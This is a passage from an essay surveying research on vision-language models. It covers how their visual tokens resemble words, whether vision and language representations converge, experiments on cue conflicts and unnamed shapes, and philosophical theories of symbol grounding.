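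| "Top" or "bottom" task, language model trained as well | 42.1% | 0.0 |

A different random start replaced half of the nearest words, mostly with similar ones, so exactly which word comes first is not very informative. The last two rows are more important. For these, the researchers trained the model to answer questions like "Where is the mug?" with "top" or "bottom" instead of writing captions. Interpretability dropped by 30 points or more, and the words that still counted as interpretable were the same few generic ones, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Visual tokens resemble the words for clocks and towers largely because training rewarded the model for mentioning them.

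An early experiment that Krojer and colleagues describe in an appendix raises a further doubt about what resemblance measures. They trained models to list the colours of the squares in simple mosaics. Using EmbeddingLens, they found few colour words near the tokens, fewer sensible matches in fact than for ordinary photographs. A token may therefore contain what the model needs in order to answer "red" without lying near "red" in the table of word vectors. (They had not yet invented LatentLens, which might have found more.)

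### Training patches to match words

Ordinary training scores only the text, so visual tokens come to resemble words as a by-product. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, train for the resemblance directly. Suppose a picture contains a cat and someone has drawn a box around it. Let P′ be the patches inside the box, Q the patches outside it, and p(cat | s) the probability that LogitLens gives to "cat" at patch s in the last layer. Their extra penalty is

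L = −(1/|P′|) Σ log p(cat | s) − (1/|Q|) Σ log(1 − p(cat | s))

where the first sum runs over P′ and the second over Q. It is low when patches on the cat give "cat" a high probability and the others give it a low one. They add half of this penalty to the usual one for predicting text.

This makes the model's internal map of the cat sharper. On one test of finding the object that a phrase describes, the map's overlap with the object's true outline rose from 54.5% after ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-VL to 65.9% with the extra penalty. The penalty trains for this directly, so it is more surprising that LLaVA-1.5 also got better at pointing to kinds of object that were not in the fine-tuning data, with the median error falling from about 13 pixels to 9. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 90.5% to 93.9% on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, but only from 80.6% to 80.9% on a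 general test of questions about pictures.

It makes sense that the gain on general questions is small, because the penalty acts on the last layer's output at each patch, which the model does not use to produce its answer. Words receive information only from patch outputs in earlier layers, so the penalty can help only by changing those layers. Labelling every patch with the right word makes the model easier to inspect and somewhat better at locating things, but a model can apparently answer most questions about a picture without such labels.

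### Whether vision and language models converge

A small network can connect a vision encoder to a separately trained language model, which suggests that the two already organize the world in similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave.

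Their main test used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures with captions. For each picture they found the ten others whose vectors were most similar in a vision model. For its caption they found the ten most similar captions in a language model. The score for item i is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

sᵢ = |Nᵥ(i) ∩ Nₗ(i)| / k, with k = 10

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Back into Plato's Cave* with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama. They got a score of 0.135, which means the two models shared a little more than one neighbour in ten. Unrelated models would average about 0.01. Huh and colleagues had found that the score rises as language models get better.

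But when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. In a small collection, both kinds of model may match a car with the only other car, but in a large one the vision model may pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, agreement stayed steady as they added pictures. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. More detailed captions narrowed the gap only up to 100 to 250 words.

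Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) criticise the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They point out that larger models can score higher even when they have nothing in common, because their vectors have more dimensions and they have more layers from which researchers can pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs to see what scores chance alone would produce, and corrected for it. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations then disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that those neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the collection, so the remaining agreement was again about broad categories.

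The hypothesis still has some support. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share a semantic structure that reflects even subtle distinctions in human judgments. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that better language models align more closely with vision models if the captions are informative enough. With detailed human-written captions, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its alignment was 0.66, and cutting the captions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59. Alignment scores between vision and language models reached above 0.3 in these tests, compared with about 0.5 between two models of the same kind. But the study used collections of 1,024 pairs, so its results do not answer the objection about fine detail.

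*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tests give different results because they look for agreement of different strengths. Sharing neighbours is among the weakest forms of agreement, while the hypothesis claims one of the strongest. The evidence supports the weak form fairly well, and that may be all a projector needs to place an image patch of a clock tower near "clocks". The evidence gives less reason to think that the language model's vectors reflect differences between individual clocks.

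### Changing the tokens to see what happens

The nearest-neighbour evidence does not show that a model uses what a lens reveals. Krojer and colleagues admit that they do not know whether the words they find influence the answers. They tried deleting 30% of the tokens, choosing either interpretable or uninterpretable ones, but left out the results because some of the language models behaved strangely.

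A model's internal vectors can have very little effect on its accuracy. Some models produce extra vectors before they answer, which their developers intend as steps of visual reasoning. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) describes replacing these vectors with uninformative dummies in four designs. For every model and set of questions, at least one kind of dummy kept accuracy within two percentage points of the original.

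Image tokens matter more to a model's answer than word tokens do. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), a study of how models resolve conflicts between what a picture shows and what language suggests, reports experiments that replace a model's internal activity partway through its computation. Replacing the activity at the word positions changed at most 2% of the answers in any of nine models, while replacing it at the image token positions had most or all of the effect of replacing it at every position.

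An image token can encode information about objects outside its own patch. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model sees a red square to the left of a blue one. When the researchers swap in the left and right strips of visual tokens from a picture with the opposite order, the model answers that the blue square is on the left. Swapping only the tokens on the squares does not reliably have this effect, so tokens on the plain background help to encode which square is on the left. A lens that matched those tokens with "background" would describe their patches correctly but would not show what they contribute to the answer.

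The most direct test of whether word vectors can work inside an image is by Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. For each word t they compute the direction in a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word:

vₜ = Jᵀuₜ

Here uₜ is the word's row in the output table, and the matrix J describes how small changes in that layer affect the last layer on average. They computed these directions in several language models, including Llama-3.1-8B, which has only processed text, and in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-2B. Then they used 1,446 words, none of which named a test object, to find a rotation that lines up one model's directions with the other's.

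They took Llama's direction for "elephant", subtracted its direction for "dog", rotated the result and added it to the image patches of a dog photograph as they came out of Qwen's vision encoder. Qwen then answered that the photograph showed an elephant. When they put two dog photographs side by side and altered only one half, Qwen named the new animal or object in that half alone in 92% of tests. The rate was about the same, 90%, when that half really showed the new animal or object. Without the alteration, Qwen almost never made this mistake.

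The choice of direction explains part of the effect. It was chosen to make the model produce "elephant", and it can do so whatever the picture, since the same kind of change also worked on 26% of plain grey images. But the added vector did more than put a word in the model's output. The effect depended on location and was much stronger on pictures of the object that the researchers had subtracted. When they asked ten questions about visual attributes without naming the object, the answers shifted to fit the new object in 74% of cases, compared with 6% without the change.

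Murphy and Brostow also tested image classifiers that had never processed text and only sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. Word directions from language models raised the odds of the matching category about twentyfold, though in log odds this effect was less than a quarter as strong as that of the classifier's own directions. But people chose those categories, and each has an English name. DINOv2, which had no such categories to learn, showed no such alignment. DINOv2's tokens did resemble words in LatentLens, but a projector trained on captions had connected them to a language model. Together with the "top" or "bottom" experiment, this suggests that models organize images as words do mainly when people train them to produce words or categories.

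### Interpretable and conceptual

Even if the token on the church tower resembles "clocks" and changing it changes the answer, its content could still be nonconceptual. People can describe nonconceptual states in words, as vision scientists do when they speak of zero-crossings. LatentLens likewise matches tokens to researchers' own words. Whether the token's content is conceptual depends on what the model can do with it.

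It is also unclear whether the token represents clocks. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to claims about convergence. If a state usually occurs when there is a dog but sometimes occurs when there is a horse in poor light, its causes alone do not determine whether it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents dogs-or-dimly-lit-horses and is always right. The token on the tower might occur with clocks, with pale discs high up on buildings, or with pictures whose captions mention clocks. Finding a similar token in a second model does not settle which of these it represents, because that token could be ambiguous in the same way. Landau and Keren think researchers should look at how the rest of the system uses a state and how this use contributes to the system's success or failure. This is a reason to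 prefer interventions to measures of similarity.

Interventions could also test whether a model recombines what it represents, as Evans's generality constraint requires of concepts. A researcher could take the difference between the tokens of a cracked plate and those of an intact one, add it to the tokens of a mug, and ask the model about the mug. If the model answered that the mug is cracked and might leak, and that the plate beside it is fine, the added vector would be functioning partly as the concept CRACKED. Captions mention cracked mugs often enough that the model might have learned that combination as a whole, so the test should include unusual cases, like a cracked bar of soap. Murphy and Brostow's attribute questions come close to this test, but they replace one whole object with another rather than combining a property with new objects.

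A model that passed would have something like a concept in Byrne's sense, a capacity to judge that things are cracked. For McDowell, it would also need some idea of what counts for and against a mug being cracked. The model would have to show this in its answers when, for instance, the mug looks cracked in one photograph and whole in the next.

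## Experiments on what models can do with what they see

A vision-language model can answer a question about a photograph without using it. If someone asks what colour the banana in a photograph is, "yellow" is a good guess from text alone. Researchers therefore compare models trained with and without images, or test models on pictures for which the usual answer is wrong. Most of these experiments use open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. These models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, which may not share their failures.

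### Colours learned from text

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, asked whether processing sentences about colours, without ever processing a colour, is enough for text-only models to represent orange as closer to red than to blue. They used a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour chips. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the CIELAB positions of the chips given that name. CIELAB is a colour space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. The researchers then took the vectors for the same 18 words from BERT and two other language models of that period, and checked whether colours that are close together in CIELAB are also close together in the models' vector spaces.

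They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated rankings. When the colour words appeared in sentences, BERT's best layer scored around 0.25. The correlation was modest, but it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet was close to purple and lavender and far from olive and grey, but the order of colours within such clusters did not reliably match.

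In a second test, a linear map predicted each chip's position from the vectors of the words people had used for it. The score was the share of the variation the map explained, minus the share it explained after shuffling. BERT's best score was 0.76, but simple counts of which words occur near each colour word scored 0.70 to 0.72. The way people use colour words therefore reflects much of the rough layout of colours, and a simple model can pick it up.

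People born blind also learn from language what things look like. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites research in which blind people's knowledge of animals' appearance mostly matched sighted people's but differed on colour. It also cites evidence that language models recover the boundaries of human categories but lose finer distinctions. They would probably lose the distinction between red₂₇ and red₂₉, since people rarely write about such small differences.

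### Whether images change what a model does with words

If images enrich a model's concepts, the model might also do better on questions that come without a picture. *Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) compared two text-only Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 vision models Meta built from them, using seven sets of text questions. It scored each question for concreteness, based on people's ratings of how directly the senses can experience what a word stands for. By this measure, "apple" is more concrete than "justice".

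The smaller vision model answered 77.5% of the questions correctly, against 68.0% for its text-only counterpart. The larger one scored 85.5%, against 78.8%. The advantage was greatest on the most concrete questions, as one would expect if images of apples had improved the model's grasp of "apple".

But images probably did not cause this difference. Meta gave Llama vision by inserting layers that bring in information from an image encoder. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this method guarantees that adding vision does not affect performance on text-only tasks. *Llama Herd Expands*, an article on the release of Llama 3.2, likewise reports that Llama 3.2 responds to text exactly as Llama 3.1 does. If so, the two models in each pair should have given the same answers, and the gap must have another cause, such as a difference in how the researchers ran them. Roy and colleagues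 mention word frequency as a possible confound, but it could not make two models that process text identically give different answers.

Other comparisons have had mixed results. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, found that models with vision training often did better on text questions that depend on knowing what kind of thing something is, for example that a dachshund is a dog. They concluded that the training had hardly changed this knowledge but had made the models better at using it. But *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA did worse than Vicuna, the language model it was built from, on text questions about science and general knowledge.

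Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, designed a text task on which seeing should help. They generated short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, listing the coordinates of all the edges in shuffled order, and asked models to count the shapes of each kind. A person would probably sketch the lines. Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral, two open models, did far better with the finished drawing than with the program. But given only the program, they did no better than the text-only models from which their developers built them. Classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors recovered no more information about the shapes from the vision models than from the text-only ones.

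Singh and colleagues then trained a Qwen2.5-VL model to compute from a program the internal vectors it would have computed from the drawing. The model got better at counting shapes from programs, even though this training included no counting questions or answers. It also improved on more complex drawings than those in the training data. So the model could learn to apply to text what it had learned from images, but ordinary training had not taught it to.

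A concept in Byrne's sense should be usable whether or not the thing is in view. The models in this experiment could recognize rectangles in a drawing, but this ability did not help them find rectangles in a list of coordinates. This does not show that they had two unconnected concepts of a rectangle, because a person without a pencil might also fail to find the rectangles in a long list of coordinates.

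### Unusual combinations

To recombine concepts as Evans's generality constraint requires, a model must track which property belongs to which object. In 2022, Tristan Thrush and colleagues tested a similar ability with Winoground, a set of 400 items, each with two pictures and two captions. The two captions in each item use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People matched most of the captions to the right pictures, while the models of the time did little better than chance.

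Some of those models, including CLIP, represented each picture as a single vector. Such a vector can easily encode that a picture contains plants, a lightbulb and one thing surrounding another without encoding which surrounds which. A vision-language model does not have this particular limitation, because its many visual tokens can encode such relations, as they did for the red and blue squares.

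In a more recent test of unusual combinations, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs to make purple bananas and green stop signs, then asked six open models for the colour of the object marked by a box. The models gave the new colour for 64 to 79% of the pictures. Captions seldom mention purple bananas, so the models must usually have taken the colour from the picture.

Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" still made the models 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the colour in the picture. As the researchers removed more of the colour from the photographs, the word's relative influence grew in five of the six models. That is reasonable up to a point, because it makes sense to rely more on what one knows about bananas when the light is bad.

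Models have more trouble with an unusual number of parts. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs, such as a horse with five. Three open models, each with about 4 billion parameters or fewer, almost never gave the right number. Larger models have made similar mistakes. In a study by An Vo and colleagues, first released in 2025 and cited by Li and colleagues, six of the leading models of the time often described what a thing is usually like instead of what the picture showed.

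A model may also be unable to compare two images. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes adding vision to frozen text-only models, the largest with 743 billion parameters, by training only about 50 million new parameters. The largest model scored 71.4% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about pictures. But none of the models learned to compare images, a task their training data did not include, and using a larger language model did not help.

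This limitation is strange. If someone could tell us the colour of the mug in each of two photographs but not whether the colours were the same, we would wonder what she meant by "blue". But the problem may come from the adapter rather than the model's concepts. An adapter trained on only one image at a time may not have learned to encode two images in a way that lets the language model compare them.

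### When the image and the text disagree

Suppose a model has to judge the position of a marker on a ruled line. The picture shows the marker at 0.60, but a sentence gives a range of positions with its midpoint at 0.50. If the model answers 0.52, it has moved a fifth of the way from the text towards the picture, so it has given the picture a weight of 0.2. An ideal observer would choose this weight according to how reliable the two sources are. If the errors from both sources follow a bell curve, the ideal weight for the picture is

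w = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σᵢ² + 1/σₜ²)

where σᵢ is the typical error of estimates from the picture and σₜ is the typical error of estimates from the text. If the picture's errors are twice as large as the text's, w is 0.2.

Xie and Alanwar tested six open models in this way, using six levels of blur and noise in the picture and six widths for the range in the sentence. They estimated each source's reliability from the errors a model made when given only that source. All six models gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable relative to the text, but most of them adjusted much less than they should have. If a model followed the ideal exactly, plotting its weights against the ideal ones would give a slope of 1. The slopes ranged from 0.11 for Phi-4-multimodal to 0.82 for Qwen3-VL-32B. These figures treat every position within the stated range as equally likely. With a bell curve instead,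 the slopes ranged from 0.23 to 0.99.

These averages make the models look more careful than they were. Between 39 and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model that gave the picture an average weight of 0.3 may have copied the text most of the time and read the picture the rest of the time. Such a model would not be weighing the two sources against each other, even if its average answer was close to the ideal. With a clean picture and an exact sentence, though, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the picture too much weight (0.70).

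Li and colleagues tested whether models can ignore a source of information when told to. They might show a model the Eiffel Tower in a desert and ask what surrounds it. The right answer is "desert" if the model is told to consider only the image, and "cityscape" if it is told to ignore the image. Models made mistakes under both instructions. One model, told to consider only the image, said that a five-legged horse had four legs. When told to ignore the image, it said that the outside of a watermelon is red, because the pictured watermelon had a red rind.

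Fine-tuning made the models better at this. Li and colleagues found a single direction in a model's internal vectors that controlled how much it relied on the picture, and shifting the vectors along that direction changed this reliance even without an instruction. The models were much better at following or ignoring a false sentence than a misleading picture, and the difference was greater in larger models.

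John, in the tie shop, can tell a customer how a tie looks or what colour it is, depending on the question. The models in this experiment could often produce both answers but did not reliably give the one the instruction called for.

Famous pictures are a special case because a model may have learned the textbook answer. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered classic visual illusions. Many models gave the same answer as before even when the alteration had made it wrong.

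### Robots that can ignore their instructions

A robot policy is a network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Many policies contain a vision-language model, so researchers can use them to test whether words affect what a system does as well as what it writes. Xie and Alanwar tested two such policies in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with household objects. They kept the scene the same and replaced the instruction with one from a different task.

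In one group of tasks, the same scene allows ten different goals, so only the instruction identifies the right one. The policy OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97% of these trials. In another group, each task has its own arrangement of objects, so during training the scene alone was enough to identify the task. Here OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in at most 1% of trials, even when the instruction named another object in view. It did the scene's usual task instead, and did the same in 97 to 100% of trials when the instruction was gibberish.

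The second policy, π0.5, also followed new instructions in 97% of trials in the first group. In the second group it followed them in 28%, did the scene's usual task in 30%, and completed neither task in 42%. So the instruction still had some effect on it, but often only enough to keep it from completing either task.

Judged by its normal trials alone, OpenVLA-OFT seems to follow instructions almost perfectly in both groups. Success on familiar tasks is therefore poor evidence that words are guiding a system. The results also count against the policy having a general understanding of its instructions, because its use of them depended on whether it had needed them during training.

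A policy does not always learn to use a visible feature that perfectly predicts its task. Xie and Alanwar painted a coloured square on every training picture for the first group of tasks, with a different colour for each task, so OpenVLA-OFT could have learned to ignore its instructions and go by the squares. After this training, it still followed a conflicting instruction in 92% of trials, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. Their explanation is that the policy already had a way of using instructions that fitted the training data, so it did not need to learn about the squares.

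### What the encoder registers and the answer misses

A model can also answer wrongly even when it contains the information it needs. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with those a simple procedure could get directly from their vision encoders. In one task, a dot marks a point on an object in one photograph, such as an animal's left leg. Four lettered dots mark points on a similar object in a second photograph, and the model has to give the letter of the matching point. The simple procedure compares the encoder's vectors for the marked patches and picks the lettered patch whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to that of the first dot's patch.

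The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a model made from the encoder DINOv2 and the language model Vicuna.

| Task | Read from the encoder | Model's answer | Model's answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match points in two images of one scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Choose the nearer of two objects | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
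| Match parts that have the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Match styles of painting | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the picture with a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On several tasks, the model did no better with the picture than with a blank image. Fu and colleagues could still read most of the visual information from the visual tokens in the language model's layers, so it had not simply been lost on the way there. On most tasks, training the language model improved the answers more than training the encoder or the projector did. They conclude that the main problem is how the language model uses the visual information.

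The comparison somewhat favours the encoder. The researchers specified which patches the simple procedure should compare and how, and they trained an extra network to judge distance. The model had to find the dots, read their letters and work out the task from a sentence. So the encoder contained the information in the sense that someone who knew what to look for could extract it.

Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also conclude that open models contain reliable visual evidence but make too little use of it. They improved several models' answers without any training by highlighting the parts of the picture that the models' deep layers were already attending to. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that, on tasks that involve outlining objects, visual information builds up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then drops steeply.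 But Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that the language model could largely compensate when CLIP's patch vectors contained less information than usual about the rest of the picture.

Li and colleagues tested whether a model's visual tokens contain the altered number of legs. They trained a decoder to redraw ordinary photographs from the visual tokens in the model's last layer, then used it on the pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. Two people examined the redrawn pictures and found the altered number of legs in 93 to 98% of cases. The decoder had never trained on such animals, so it was unlikely to draw a fifth leg unless the tokens contained one. Yet the same three models almost never gave the right number.

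Li and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the legs but fail to use what they perceive, which may go too far. A redrawing can show where all the legs are even if nothing in the model represents that there are five. The original photograph also shows all five legs, but a viewer still has to count them. The experiment shows that the model's last layer retains information about the fifth leg, but not that the model counted the legs and then failed to use the count.

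### Things with names and things without

The models in Fu and colleagues' table are now old, and later small models are better at matching parts of objects. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on the same kind of task. They separated points that have a familiar name, such as a bicycle's pedal, from points that do not, such as the place where the handlebars join the stem. When Qwen3-VL-8B could reason in words before answering, it matched 65.3% of the named points correctly, close to the 68.6% matched by directly comparing its visual tokens. For points without names, it matched only 47.9%, against 61.6% for the direct comparison.

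The difference was larger for shapes. Shahgir and colleagues asked models to find the matching shape among four, using computer-generated squiggles that have no name as well as familiar shapes like stars and circles. Qwen3-VL-8B matched the familiar shapes almost perfectly, but only 57.1% of the squiggles. When it reasoned in words first, this fell to 37.7%, because it made up descriptions that misled it. Comparing the visual tokens directly gave the right answer 86.1% of the time. The smaller versions of the model matched 29.0% and 48.4% of the squiggles without reasoning first, so much larger models may do considerably better.

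These models seem to match two things by finding a word for each and comparing the words, whereas a person can see that two squiggles are the same without having a word for either. The models' visual tokens contain more detail than words can express, as people's experience of the paint chips seemed to, but much of the extra detail doesn't affect their answers.

Shahgir and colleagues then taught two of the models names for the squiggles. The names were ordinary nouns, people's names or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The models were trained on single pictures and were never asked to match shapes across two pictures. Qwen3-VL-2B, which had matched 29.0% of the squiggles, now matched 86.0% with ordinary nouns, 70.2% with people's names and 62.8% with random strings. Gemma3-4B rose from 30.5% to between 41.0% and 65.1%, depending on the kind of name, and did best with random strings. In its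 written reasoning, a model would now call both the reference shape and one of the options a "brick".

The models therefore used the new names in a different task from the one in which they had learned them. This is better evidence of something like a concept than correct labelling would be, because a habit of producing "brick" whenever shown a particular squiggle would not by itself let a model conclude that two pictures match.

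A small model can, however, learn to compare shapes without putting them into words. When Shahgir and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B directly on matching squiggles, it matched 98.7% of new squiggles of similar complexity. It also matched at least 90% of simple mazes, which look nothing like squiggles and were not in its training data. Ordinary training on captions and questions apparently does little to develop this ability.

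### Learning a word from one example

McDowell thinks people can coin a word for any aspect of what they see, as the birdwatcher did with "quiff". She coined it after a single look, whereas the models that learned names for squiggles needed training that changed their weights. A closer comparison would be to introduce a word mid-conversation and test whether the model can use it straight away.

In 2021, Maria Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tested whether an early vision-language model called Frozen, which joined a trained vision encoder to a frozen language model, could learn new words from a few pictures. They showed it pictures labelled with made-up words like "dax" and "blicket", then asked it to label a new picture with one of the two words. Frozen chose the right word only somewhat more often than chance, but without any change to its weights. Adapters for much larger frozen models are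 a natural successor to this work, but those models had not learned to compare pictures, which is necessary for learning "dax" from one picture and applying it to another.

A test with paint chips would connect these experiments to the debate about human perception. A researcher could show a model red₂₇ and call the shade "florp", then show it red₂₇ and red₂₉ side by side and ask which is florp. If the model chose correctly, the researcher could ask whether a florp wall would match a curtain in red₂₉, to see whether the model could also reason with the new word.

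People might fail such a test because, as Kelly suggested, they soon forget the exact shade. Forgetting would not explain a model's failure, because its visual tokens for the first chip normally remain available, unchanged, while it processes the second. If a classifier could distinguish the two chips' tokens but the model could not identify which chip was florp, the model would encode the difference between the shades without being able to express it in words.

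## Theories of what grounds a model's concepts

Suppose a model passes the paint-chip test and can say which of two reds is florp. It can then use the word, but philosophers would still disagree about whether "florp" in its answers refers to a shade of red, because they disagree about what reference requires and whether the model has to see anything.

### Harnad's dictionary

Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990, when many AI programs worked by applying explicit rules to symbols such as APPLE and FRUIT. These rules depend only on a symbol's shape, so a program would run just as well if its developers renamed every APPLE to G47. People who read the output take APPLE to mean apples. Harnad asked what could make the symbol mean apples without anyone interpreting it, since the program is like a person trying to learn a first language from nothing but a dictionary, where each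 word is defined only by other words.

Harnad's solution was to have some symbols name categories that the system can recognize through its senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the proposal as using two kinds of representation. Iconic representations preserve the shape of the pattern that an object casts on the sensory surface. Categorical representations keep only the features that help distinguish a category's members from other things. In Harnad's best-known example, a system that can already recognize horses and stripes learns from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and can then recognize the first zebra it sees. He expected neural networks to learn the sensory categories and a symbolic program to do the rest.

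Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, applies the same idea to language models. "Apple" is directly grounded for someone who can recognize and handle apples. Most words don't need direct grounding, because people can learn them from other words. He reports that about 1,000 directly grounded words would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. Those 1,000 cannot also get their meaning from definitions, because the definitions would then be circular.

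A correspondent suggested to Harnad that language models are grounded indirectly, through the experiences of the people who wrote their training text, much as blind people know about colours from what others tell them. Harnad answers that a blind person can learn from this testimony only because touch, hearing and the other senses have already grounded enough of her words. A text-only model has no grounded words to start from. Its sentences mean something only to its users, and he thinks it is no better than Siri in this respect. He says that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at" grounding, provided that it could do nearly everything people can do.

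Vision-language models fall between the two. They can find the apples in a photograph but cannot pick one up, so they have at most half of the ability Harnad requires. Handling objects is not enough either, because a robot policy can move the right objects while ignoring its instructions.

Harnad's sensory categories differ in purpose from the Given, though they may look like a new version of it because the meaning of everything else is supposed to rest on them. The Given is supposed to justify beliefs, whereas Harnad wants to explain what words are about. Sellars himself held that "red" could not mean red unless it was associated with red things. A system also has to learn these categories, usually by sorting things wrongly and being corrected, so it does not merely receive them.

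Harnad's categories would become a Given if he claimed that sorting apples from pears amounts to knowing that something is an apple. The parrot in John's tie shop can sort ties without knowing anything about them. Harnad avoids this problem by requiring his robot to do nearly everything people can do. Such a robot would also draw conclusions from what it saw and take back its mistakes, which the parrot cannot do.

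### Five kinds of grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière raise Harnad's question again for systems that compute with vectors, and call it the vector grounding problem. The symbols in older programs are arbitrary, but a model gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. Harnad thinks this makes no difference, because a computer multiplies vectors the same way whatever they mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that similarity between vectors does not by itself connect any of them to the world.

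Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the problem with a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus listens in until it has learned which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the castaways may never notice. But the octopus has never come across a coconut, and its signals about coconuts do not seem to mean anything beyond what the castaways read into them.

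Whether this intuition is right depends on what "grounding" means, and Coelho Mollo and Millière find five uses of the word. Referential grounding connects the word "mug" with mugs. Sensorimotor grounding connects the word with the system's other representations, such as representations of how a mug looks and of the movement of lifting one. Relational grounding connects it with other words, like "cup" and "handle". Two people achieve communicative grounding when they make sure they are talking about the same mug. Epistemic grounding connects the word with stored information, such as that in a shop's database.

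They argue that only referential grounding can answer Harnad's question. The other kinds connect a representation to more representations, whether images, words, another person's thoughts or database entries, which leaves open what makes those about mugs. Relational grounding has the further problem that indefinitely many networks of words could be coherent, and coherence does not determine which one fits our world. McDowell made much the same objection to Davidson's coherentism, though he was asking what gives beliefs content at all.

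Coelho Mollo and Millière classify Harnad's own proposal as sensorimotor and conclude that it fails. Harnad objects that he meant an ability to deal with apples themselves, not a link between two representations. He seems right about what he meant, but he still faces Fodor's problem about dogs and dimly lit horses, because an ability to sort apples cannot by itself make it an error to call a wax apple an apple.

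Another thought experiment is meant to counter the idea that rich sensory data would be enough to ground a model's concepts. In it, millions of people have an implant from birth that records everything they perceive and every movement they make. Engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds from what came before. The network would connect the word "mug" with sights, sounds and movements in enormous detail. But like a language model, it would only predict the next item in a sequence that people had produced, and it would never deal with a mug itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that such recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree.

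Similar structure is not enough to ground a concept either. The vectors for colour words in BERT reflected some of the relations among colours, but one can find a match between almost any two collections of things, given enough freedom in choosing which relations to compare. Something other than structure has to make the vector for "orange" be about orange, though structure can help.

### Information and selection

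Coelho Mollo and Millière take their account of reference from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by what it is for. In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière require two things of a system's internal states:

1. The states stand in appropriate causal-informational relations to the world.
2. They have a history of selection that has given them the function of carrying this information.

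Smoke meets the first condition, since fire causes it and its presence is a sign of fire. But smoke represents nothing, because it was not selected for being a sign. Cells in the early visual system meet both conditions. They respond to edges in the scene, and evolution kept them because they do. Selection explains how these cells can be wrong, since a cell that fires when there is no edge has failed to do what it was selected for. Smoke without fire is not an error, because smoke was never selected to indicate fire.

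A text-only model could meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text. They live among mugs and rainstorms, so the patterns in the text depend partly on those things. The connection is indirect, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and can still think about it. They learned of it from others, who had often learned of it from others too, and the model adds one more link to this kind of chain. On this view, a model refers to things by way of people, as most of us refer to uranium by way of physicists, and it does so whether or not anyone interprets its output.

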